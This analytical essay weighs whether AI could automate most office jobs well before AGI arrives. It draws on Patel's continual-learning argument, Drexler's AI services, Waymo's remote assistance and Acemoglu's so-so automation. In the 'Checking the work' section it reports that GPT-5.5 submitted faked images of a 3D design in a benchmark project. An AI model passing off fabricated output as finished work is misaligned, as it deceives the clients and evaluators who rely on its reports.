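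Patel compares the problem to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will ever play well, however good the notes become, because the skill has to build up in one person's brain. Patel says users of language models can only write better notes. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, later agreed with him about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

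Patel also gave two dates on which he would take an even bet. The first was 2028, for AI that could do his small company's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Bricken and Douglas expected roughly this by the end of 2026. Patel's second date was 2032, for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He thought such AI might quickly become superintelligent, even without better algorithms, because its copies could share what they learned. So in his view, the ability that would let AI take over most office jobs would also bring AGI, or something beyond it.

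The dispute is partly about the difference between automating tasks and automating occupations. Bricken talked about tasks, and Patel agreed that AI would automate many of those. If AI took over 40 per cent of the hours in white-collar work and lower prices raised demand by a quarter, employment would fall to 1.25 × 0.6, or 75 per cent of its original level. That 25 per cent loss is the largest Patel would allow, and it could happen without AI doing any job from start to finish.

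The rest of the dispute is about how much of a job developers can prepare a model for. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that it would never be worth building a separate training process for every small task in a particular laboratory, such as reading slides prepared its way, and that people are valuable because they don't need one for each part of their job.

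Whether he is right depends on how many workplaces share a task. Suppose it costs $50,000 to train a model for one small task, and the model then saves each workplace $500 a year. If 10,000 workplaces have the same task, the savings repay the cost in about four days. If only one laboratory has it, repayment takes a hundred years. Douglas is probably right about work that is much the same everywhere, while Patel is probably right about work that depends on one laboratory's slides or one client's habits. Neither measured how much of a typical job's hours go to each kind of work. Patel's conclusion that a fixed set of skills can't automate "even a single job" seems too strong for jobs such as scripted call-centre work.

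Patel admits that his sense of what jobs require has been unreliable. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He underestimated what office work requires, whereas Hofstadter had overestimated what chess requires. Patel expects to be surprised again, and to find in 2030 that models have become much better at continual learning but still can't do everything a knowledge worker does.

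This argument risks circularity, because in the same essay Patel defines AGI as, roughly, AI that can completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Near-total office automation therefore requires AGI by definition. But evidence could refute his claim about continual learning, which would be wrong under any definition of AGI if AI took over most office jobs while its ability to learn stayed fixed.

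### Ways around learning on the job

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks firms could manage without humanlike learning by rebuilding their work around what models can do, instead of waiting for models that fit "human-shaped holes". He says that with enough effort he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, so no student would have to learn it. He also points out that employers already spend a lot on training people. An American doctor needs a degree, four years of medical school and four more of residency. A firm willing to spend that much could train a specialised model and have it refer unusual cases to a supervisor.

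This is a good argument about tasks, but it works less well for occupations. Someone still has to handle the unusual cases, and in many jobs those may be most of what the employer is paying for. A law firm could rebuild its document review around a model and still need a paralegal to track down a witness who won't return calls.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that a model could adapt within a session if the software around it supplied the right records at the right moment, and he expected this to feel like rapid learning by about 2027. Patel considers the most ambitious form of this idea in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context, the material it can consult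 while answering.

Patel's reply is partly about memory. In Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, the stored context grows by 320 kilobytes with each token, the small unit of text or video that a model processes. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so video of six months' work, or roughly a thousand hours, would fill 320 terabytes. Text needs far less space and newer designs compress the context, so this practical obstacle may not last. Patel also argues that people learn a job by keeping a few useful lessons and forgetting the rest, not by keeping a perfect record of every day.

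A model can keep lessons permanently only if developers change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, told Patel in September 2026 that after hundreds of small updates to the weights with the usual methods, models begin to lose general abilities they had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less damage but adds little new knowledge, according to 张's Chinese summary of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Transformer reports that Douglas had predicted a solution to continual learning in 2026. In August of that year, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described it as something to come.

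Many kinds of work are also hard for a model to practice. Developers can have a thousand copies of a model try to fix the same broken program. Patel says they can't have a thousand copies make the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them, and he thinks this helps explain why AI has been slow to master ordinary computer use. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but it seems much harder to set up a thousand identical attempts at winning a lawsuit or running a business, where the result may take years and depends on other people.

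The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a position in between. In 2025 he doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress, but he thought the main obstacle for most useful tasks was something other than learning on the job. At the time, AI agents couldn't match what a software engineer could do in three hours, usually because they got confused. He also thought the gap in learning was one of degree, since models judged their own work less reliably than people do and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. If Greenblatt is right, there may be no single ability that today's AI lacks and office workers have. Automation and generality would then increase together, which is still awkward for anyone who expects a lot of one and very little of the other.

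### What Patel thinks now

Patel has since become far more confident that AGI is near. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because he now expects AI to automate AI research, which in December 2025 he had found "super implausible" for systems that couldn't learn as well as a child. He came to expect this because AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours without showing much ability to ask deep new questions.

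His view of jobs has not changed, however. On 24 November he said it was "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6, OpenAI's latest generation of models, and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. It can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, "but it can't be my video editor". He expects narrow progress in AI research to produce general intelligence, which would then take over the jobs. In response to the evidence, he has moved both forecasts earlier together, as he should if one depends on the other.

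Some people share Patel's premise but have longer timelines. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that real AI agents were about a decade away, and he gave a similar timeline for AGI. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that by agents Karpathy meant something "almost like an employee or an intern". Someone who holds this view but doesn't expect AGI until 2060 should probably expect such agents later too.

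### Freelance projects

The best evidence on how much paid work AI can do without learning on the job is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

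In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The next-best model, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3 per cent.

The best score rose more than sixfold in less than nine months, which weakens the argument that AI can do almost no whole pieces of paid work until it learns like a person. But Fable 5 still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects. Some of the improvement came from the kind of workaround Mowshowitz and Lambert had in mind. In the July test, a second agent played a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The limit for Fable 5 was $150 a project, close to the median freelancer's price.

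Patel can accept all of this, because the test leaves out most of what he thinks AI lacks. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people or whose results take time to appear, and they made sure that each brief and its files contained everything necessary. An agent can pass the test by editing one video from a complete brief. Patel wants an editor who knows after six months what his audience likes, and even a score of 100 per cent on the index would not show that an AI could do that job.

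The rise doesn't show that narrow systems are enough either. The same general-purpose model attempts every project, across 23 categories of work, so the index has tracked AI becoming more general as well as more useful. That fits the view that automation and generality increase together. The index would count against that view only if similar scores came from a collection of specialised programs, or from models whose general abilities had stopped improving.

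AI seems to be doing less well at work that depends on knowing one's employer. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require gathering context from around the organisation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models averaged 65 per cent on the scoring scheme in October. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two named in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results come from one unusual employer, so they are weak evidence about offices in general. But models that average 65 per cent are far from useless, and in an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

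### Checking the work

An employee also has to be dependable, and AI's best performances are little evidence of that. 新智元 reports that in one 3D-modelling project on the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its design, and that a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of human ones, they ranked the models in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. To judge a project fairly, the AI judges had to open the files in professional software and examine them as a paying client would, which is also what AI agents do worst.

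Small failure rates matter in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. An employer then has to pay someone to check the work, which may make using the machine cost more than having a person do the job.

The cause of such failures determines whether they support the view that broad automation needs general intelligence. In 2025, Bricken told Patel that he still thought the problem with AI agents was unreliability. Douglas had changed his mind and thought they lacked context and struggled with loosely defined work that required a lot of exploration. If Bricken is right, developers might make models dependable enough for office work without making them any better at learning from six months in a job. Douglas's diagnosis is closer to Patel's, although Douglas expected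 that more training would solve the problem.

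## The view that specialised systems can automate most work

Someone can accept that no machine will soon learn a job the way a person does and still expect machines to do most jobs. Many limited systems, each good at its own kind of task, might together do most of the work in the economy, especially if employers change the work to suit them. And if AGI needs a technology that nobody is using to automate offices today, the two forecasts are largely independent. AGI keeps its broad sense here but must be a single system, because the argument has little force if a collection of programs counts as AGI. Automation again means feasible automation of whole occupations, unless stated otherwise.

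### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), develops this idea in the most detail. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large number of services, whereas earlier writers had usually pictured one mind pursuing goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A first-rate translation service might draw on extensive knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. Drexler uses the term *comprehensive AI services* for services that can do practically everything people want done, including developing new services.

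This suggests an answer to Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that AI can't learn on the job. An employee has to learn and work with the same brain, but a company can gather experience from every copy of a system, train a better version and deploy it, so the copies at work never have to learn anything. Drexler pointed out that self-driving car developers could learn this way from millions of miles of driving a day. The approach helps less with knowledge specific to one workplace, unless developing a new service becomes cheap enough to do for a single customer.

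Drexler compares services to tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. A system could find the right service by representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, and picking the service nearest to the task. Alibaba already used a similar method to recommend products, across billions of items and customers. If no service is near enough, a slower service that uses more resources trains a new one to fill the gap.

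Real jobs, however, produce problems that require several specialised abilities at once. Our paralegal may have a witness who has stopped returning calls because of an illness in the family, a filing due on Friday, and a partner who hates asking for extensions. In a single phone call, she may need legal knowledge, tact and a sense of what the partner will tolerate. With 500 specialised services there are about 20.7 million ways to choose three, so nobody could test every combination in advance. Drexler proposes that coordinating services work out which abilities an unfamiliar situation requires and combine the results, but a coordinator that could do this reliably for any job would have much of what people mean by general intelligence.

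Drexler would probably agree. He writes that services this broad and well integrated would themselves constitute "general artificial intelligence", differing from the usual picture of AGI mainly in that they needn't form a single agent. So his report supports only one version of the two beliefs, in which services soon do most work and a single agent that can do all of it is far away. On his account, such an agent might come late because nobody gains much by building one when services already do everything useful. But he expects agents to become easier to build as services improve. The delay would then depend on everyone continuing to see no point in building one, which seems a weak basis for being 90 per cent sure of a date.

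### How far ahead of AGI the services would come

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was broadly sympathetic to Drexler's forecast, tried to make it testable in 2019. He listed cognitively difficult jobs, such as lawyer, doctor, accountant, scientist and chief executive, and predicted that over 75 per cent of them would be automatable within 75 per cent of the time until someone developed a single superhuman AGI, meaning one system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. A job counts as automatable once a publicly available AI service either lets a person as skilled as a specialist do it just as well in under a quarter of the time the specialist used to take, or lets someone with little training do it in about the same time as the specialist. Ngo said the numbers were arbitrary.

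The prediction is about proportions, so the gap in years depends on how far away AGI is. If superhuman AGI arrives *T* years after 2019, the jobs must be automatable within the first 0.75*T* years, at least 0.25*T* years before AGI.

| Superhuman AGI arrives in | Latest date for automating 75% of the jobs | Shortest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2028 | 3 years |
| 2035 | 2031 | 4 years |
| 2045 | mid-2038 | 6.5 years |
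| 2075 | 2061 | 14 years |
| 2099 | 2079 | 20 years |

The prediction guarantees a gap of two decades only if superhuman AGI arrives at least 80 years after 2019, and in that case automation might not come until 2079. The prediction is compatible with automation by 2031 and no AGI before 2045, but it gives no particular reason to expect both. Someone who does expect both needs a stronger claim. If AGI arrives in 2045, the jobs must become automatable in the first 12 of the 26 years from 2019, or 46 per cent of the time. If AGI arrives in 2060, they must become automatable in the first 29 per cent of the time.

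One reader objected that if AGI were only two years away, it would be much less striking for most jobs to be automatable after a year and a half. Ngo replied that a figure in years would have revealed more about when he expected AGI than about services. This is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from his prediction whether the automation comes decades before AGI.

His standard for automation is also lower than it sounds, since a lawyer who works four times as fast may still be employed.

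Ngo suggested that deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data was plentiful without ever learning to reason generally. A program could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. Given AI's recent results in mathematics, a long gap between automating most work and reaching AGI now seems more likely to come from the difficulty of learning on the job than from weak reasoning.

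### Changing the work to suit the machine

A machine can take over a task that is too hard for it if somebody first makes the task easier. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, called this *enveloping*, after the robotics term for the space a robot can reach. Manufacturers automated dishwashing by building a closed box in which racks and jets of hot water are enough, rather than a robot that stands at the sink. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a later book by Floridi points out that the plates come out just as clean, although the process is drastically different from washing by hand.

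Floridi thought AI had been astoundingly successful as engineering, which aims to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, but a "dismal disappointment" as an attempt to produce intelligence itself. He wrote that driverless vehicles were getting about more easily because their surroundings had become better suited to machines of limited ability. An interviewer for the Polish site Sztuczna Inteligencja later suggested a similar view to him, that AGI is very far off but machines keep succeeding because people envelop the world, adapting it to them. This resembles holding both beliefs, although Floridi's article gives no date for AGI and no estimate of the share of work that AI will automate.

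In warehouses, for example, robots struggle to find a book on a crowded shelf and carry it past other people. So some operators keep people off most of the floor, put markers on it for the robots to read, and store goods on movable shelves of a standard size. The robot then only has to follow a grid, lift a shelf and bring it to a worker, who picks out the book. Offices can make similar changes. A court that accepts filings only through a standard online form has already done much of the work needed to automate how it handles them. Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to rebuild firms around what models can do extends this idea to other office work.

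Redesigning a warehouse for robots is worthwhile because one owner controls the building and the same movements happen there all day. A plumber works in other people's bathrooms, and nobody is going to rebuild those to a standard plan to suit a robot.

Redesign can also move work to other people instead of to machines. At a supermarket self-checkout, barcodes make the goods easy to identify, but the customer does the scanning and packing, and an attendant corrects wrong prices and checks the age of anyone buying wine. The shop needs fewer cashiers, but unpaid customers now do much of the cashiers' work. Floridi warned that technologies might force people to adjust to them, because adjusting is sometimes the only way to make things work.

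The expected date of AGI affects whether redesign is a good investment. Suppose a warehouse refit costs $60 million and saves $6 million a year, so it takes ten years to pay for itself. An owner who expects that robots will be able to work in any building within five years should probably wait for them, while one who thinks such robots are thirty years away should go ahead with the refit. To this extent, believing that AGI is far away supports believing that work will be automated by other means. But people still have to plan and carry out all these refits, and a forecast for the end of 2031 leaves about five years to do it.

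### Driverless taxis

Companies have spent many years building a specialised system for one familiar job, driving a taxi. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) collected several early forecasts, all badly wrong. *The Guardian* predicted in 2015 that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars by the same year. In 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year.

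By 2026 driverless taxis were operating on a considerable scale. Waymo, the American market leader, had 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

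Waymo's cars still operate only in areas the company has approved. It expands those areas gradually, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Fred Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion in October. Earlier that year, Waymo had taken its cars off freeways for more than two months.

People also help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In ambiguous situations, the driving software sends the assistants a question. They answer it or, in the most complex cases, propose a path, which the software can reject (Waymo, 2024).

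All seven companies covered in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) use such helpers, and all refused to disclose how often the helpers intervene. The California data include some of this information for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which remote staff helped a car, or about four per hundred rides. The rate per mile was unchanged from the previous quarter, so the cars were not obviously becoming more independent.

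One remote assistant for every 43 cars is far less labour than one driver per car, so remote help doesn't mean that people are secretly driving the cars. However, the ratio excludes the staff who clean and retrieve the cars.

Many of the exceptions have little to do with driving. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi's door to check on a passenger who had fallen asleep. Depot workers clean up after passengers, as Reist's *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026) describes. A human taxi driver would wake the passenger and clean the car as part of the job. Human help can also go wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

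A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a further weakness. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that these requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 pm. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited at junctions for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service an hour later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that day, though not all at dark lights, and after more than 96 per cent of them the car drove on by itself. Seventy people can look after 3,000 cars when the cars get stuck one at a time, but a blackout can leave hundreds stuck at once. An employer that relies on a few people to handle exceptions has to plan for days when many occur together.

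Waymo then set up a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars would have more context and send fewer queries. This is the kind of learning Drexler had in mind, in which the company learns something and passes it to every car. It is also a small example of enveloping, since the company now gives the cars information that a human driver would have worked out by looking around.

The taxis are evidence that a specialised system, with a little human help, can do the main part of a difficult job without AGI. They are much weaker evidence that such systems will do most work soon. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and seventeen years later it has 4,000 cars in a country where hundreds of thousands of people drive passengers for a living. Companies could work on many occupations at once, and Waymo's plan to multiply its fleet by five in 14 months suggests that a system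 can spread quickly once it works. But if most occupations need similar preparation, systems that nobody has started building are unlikely to be ready by 2031. The comparison may be too pessimistic for office work, since office software should be easier to develop than a driverless car: it needs no new vehicles, and its mistakes rarely kill anyone.

### Whether AGI needs a different technology

Even if specialised systems spread faster than this, we might learn very little about AGI from their success. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers kept committing what he called, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the *first-step fallacy*. They assumed they were on a continuous path to real intelligence, so any improvement in a program counted as progress. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb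 a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

The comparison is consistent with both beliefs, because a tall tree can bear a lot of fruit. Similarly, narrow AI might be very valuable to employers without bringing AGI any closer.

The first of Mitchell's four fallacies about AI is the assumption of a continuous path to general intelligence. She noted that people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thought common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" from rules that human specialists wrote down. These systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they weren't conscious of using and so never wrote down.

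GPT-3 has turned out to be an awkward example for Mitchell, because models of the same broad kind now attempt work in dozens of fields. This shows that an impressive narrow result is sometimes a first step towards more general AI. It doesn't refute Mitchell, since a fallacious inference can still have a true conclusion.

The first-step fallacy is also a problem for the automation claim. Waymo has made a similar argument about driving, calling the idea of evolving a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", as Lambert reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial reason to take this view, since Tesla is following that strategy. But if software that handles most driving can still be far from replacing a driver, software that drafts most of a paralegal's letters may also be far from replacing a paralegal. Someone who doesn't accept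 AI's progress as evidence that AGI is near needs another reason to accept it as evidence that AI will soon automate whole occupations. Mitchell avoids this inconsistency, because she was sceptical of confident forecasts about both self-driving cars and human-level AI.

Other researchers argue that language models are the wrong technology for AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. He considers language models useful but doesn't think making them larger will lead to human-level intelligence. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might use learning methods like the brain's, also expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm. He complains that people who work on the language models of 2025 often treat AGI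 as if it will be just like those models.

Neither LeCun nor Byrnes gives much support to the claim that AGI is decades away. In 2024 LeCun said human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. Byrnes thinks that once someone finds the right algorithm, AI could go from obscure research to superintelligence very quickly. If AGI depends on an undiscovered method, the success of today's AI is a poor reason to expect AGI soon, but that doesn't make it reasonable to expect AGI late, since the discovery could come in 2029 or in 2090.

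The two forecasts would at least be coherent if they concerned separate technologies. If our forecaster's two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, just above the minimum of 70 per cent that those two probabilities allow.

This leaves very little room for doubt about the independence. Let *d* be the chance, if the automation happens, that the technology behind it is also the one that leads to AGI. Suppose that AGI before 2045 is 60 per cent likely in that case and 10 per cent likely otherwise. The overall chance of AGI before 2045, given the automation, is then

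0.6*d* + 0.1(1 − *d*) = 0.1 + 0.5*d*.

For the forecasts to be consistent, the chance of AGI can't exceed 12.5 per cent. That limits *d* to at most 5 per cent, so the forecaster must be at least 95 per cent sure that LeCun and Byrnes are right about the technology. If *d* were 20 per cent, the forecaster would still be fairly confident in their view, but the chance of AGI would rise to 20 per cent and the forecasts would contradict each other.

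It is hard to be that sure when the models that automate work keep becoming more general. In 2019 Drexler could point out that face recognition and image classification used distinct networks, and that both were very different from the networks that played Go or translated languages. He thought it would be surprising if one design were best for all these tasks. Since then, developers have found that they can train one large model on a broad mixture of material and adapt it to many tasks at a much lower cost.

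Whether specialised systems are the cheaper option depends on how many occupations a company wants to automate. Suppose it costs $10 billion to build a system for one occupation from scratch, or $500 billion to build a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each occupation. Building from scratch is cheaper for up to 55 occupations. For 500 occupations, it costs $5 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations cost $1 trillion. These figures are invented, but they suggest why specialised systems can be the best way to automate driving and a poor way to automate most work. The general model would also make automation more sudden, because the largest expense comes before the first occupation is automated and each later one is cheap to add.

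Employers may still end up using the kind of narrow services Drexler describes. A large model costs more to run than a small one, so a firm that only needs translation has good reason to use a small model derived from a large one. An economy could therefore have many narrow services that were all derived from a few very general systems, and their narrowness would not be evidence that AGI was far away.

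LeCun could reply that a model which developers must adapt to each occupation still does not learn a new job the way a person does. That is true, and by François Chollet's definition it means the model is not AGI. But someone who expects general models to automate most office work by 2031 can no longer argue that this automation will come from a technology wholly separate from any that might lead to AGI. They need another reason to think that nobody will build a model that can learn new jobs as people do before 2045.

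## The view that jobs can be lost before machines can do them

Employers can stop paying a person to do a job before a machine is able to do it. They may accept worse work because it is cheaper, or wrongly believe a vendor who says that the work won't be worse. If enough of them do so, many people could soon lose their jobs to AI while AGI, in the broad sense, remains far away, and the two beliefs would not conflict. The forecast here is about whether people will lose their jobs, whereas the last two views were about whether machines will be able to do those jobs.

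### So-so automation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace workers but does not raise productivity much. Their usual examples are self-checkouts and automated phone menus. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* quotes Acemoglu as saying that such devices cut a firm's costs "a little bit" but give it no reason to hire more people or raise wages.

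Automation usually creates some jobs as well as destroying others, because cheaper production raises demand for the work that machines don't do, as an MIT Sloan article on their research explains. A so-so technology destroys jobs without adding much of that demand.

Suppose an insurer employs 20 people to handle simple claims at $50,000 each, or $1 million a year. A software company offers to do the work for $950,000 a year. The insurer accepts, and all 20 people lose their jobs. The 5 per cent saving gives the insurer and its customers an extra $50,000 a year to spend on other things, which would pay for one new job at the old salary. If the software had cost $100,000, the same 20 people would have lost their jobs, but the $900,000 saved would have paid for 18 new ones. The $950,000 is also somebody's income, but much of it probably goes to the owners of software and computing power.

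If the software handles claims as well as the team did, this is still feasible automation, though it brings little benefit. Someone who expects it in most offices by 2031 has to explain what sort of system could do so many different jobs, a problem the last two views also faced. The present view avoids that problem only where the machine does the job worse than the people it replaces.

A reader commenting on Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* is afraid of AI that is "20% worse than the typical knowledge worker and 90% cheaper", not of superintelligence. If a bank replaces a $1 million telephone team with a $100,000 chatbot, and each of 300,000 calls a year then takes the customer 20 minutes longer, the bank saves $900,000 while its customers lose 100,000 hours, worth $1.5 million at $15 an hour. Society is worse off, but the bank will keep the chatbot unless enough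 customers leave, and they have little reason to leave if other banks have done the same.

### Acemoglu's estimates

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) treats the economy as a list of tasks. AI can replace people in a task, make them more productive at it, improve automation that already exists, or create new tasks for people. To estimate the overall gain in productivity, Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average gain on those tasks.

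He summarised the result in an article for Fortune (2024). He expected AI to have a meaningful effect on only about 4.6 per cent of tasks in the US economy within a decade, and took an average gain of about 14 per cent from existing studies of generative AI. Multiplying the two gives an increase of roughly 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than a tenth of a per cent a year, in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

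The same multiplication shows why large job losses needn't produce an economic boom. If machines took over 40 per cent of all tasks but saved only 5 per cent on each, productivity would rise by just 2 per cent.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, thinks the estimate is far too pessimistic. Following the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, he objects that Acemoglu leaves out improvements to existing automation and useful new tasks, although Acemoglu's own earlier work shows how new tasks contribute to growth. This seems a fair criticism of the productivity figure. It also weakens any forecast of lasting job losses, because displaced workers would find jobs in new tasks. The 4.6 per cent figure also reflects what AI could do in 2024, and today's systems can do much more.

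Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu still expected firms to automate only about 5 per cent of tasks profitably in the near term, and that his estimate of productivity gains over the decade had fallen slightly to 0.55 per cent. In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu argued that AI was still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs.

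He also told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. So he agrees with Dwarkesh Patel that machines won't do most work well without something like general intelligence. But he fears job losses even without it. According to Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), so-so automation frightens him more than AI that takes everyone's job, because AI that powerful would at least make the economy much more productive. In Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, he warned of a future with "none of the transformative potential of AI, but all of the labor displacement".

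This autumn he sounded more alarmed. *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) lists him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade if AI continues on its current course. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), so it would rise to 12 per cent. That figure is hard to derive from his own estimate. If employers cut 5 per cent of all jobs and none of the workers found another, unemployment would reach only 8.8 per cent. To reach 12 per cent, more than 8 per cent of jobs would have to disappear for good. Either the warning describes something worse than he thinks likely, or employers would have to cut many more jobs than AI can profitably do.

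In October he told the German magazine *Spiegel* that if we even came close to superintelligence there would no longer be a labour market, except for manual workers, narrowly specialised engineers and entrepreneurs. He thought this threat could arise within ten years. RIA Novosti's headline, *Нобелевский лауреат предрек уничтожение рынка труда из-за ИИ* (2026), presents this as a prediction that AI will destroy the labour market, but his remark was conditional. Still, the remark suggests he isn't confident that AGI is decades away.

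Acemoglu's doubts about current AI are partly about its reliability. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he suggests that the laboratories may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. The economist Joshua Gans replies that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted. If Acemoglu is right, employers might cut staff too early, because the technology would perform very well in demonstrations but fail in ordinary use.

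### Employers who overestimate AI

The writer Cory Doctorow argues that AI can't do your job, but an AI salesman can still convince your boss to fire you and replace you with it. In remarks reprinted by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, Acemoglu similarly complains that companies are marketing AI agents "as things that can replace humans". He calls this "a losing proposition".

Even a competent manager could make this mistake. The saving on salaries shows up in the next quarter's accounts, while the harm from worse service may take a year to appear and is hard to trace to any one decision. The manager also sees the software do the routine part of the job, which is the easiest part to demonstrate, and may not know how much time the team spent on everything else.

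Some employers have had to reverse such decisions. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The following month it apologised to the staff and said the jobs were not redundant after all. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for this work again, and its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Before language models were widely used, Tesla tried to automate its California assembly plant fully, which led to delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted this was a mistake, according to MIT Sloan.

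These cases show that employers do overestimate machines, but they also give reason to doubt that this will cause lasting mass displacement. The bank reversed its decision within weeks. Customers complained, calls piled up or cars came out late, so the firms had a strong reason to bring workers back. Other firms must regret their cuts without saying so, and displacement can last wherever customers have no better alternative, as in the chatbot example. But employers usually try to correct mistakes that cost them money.

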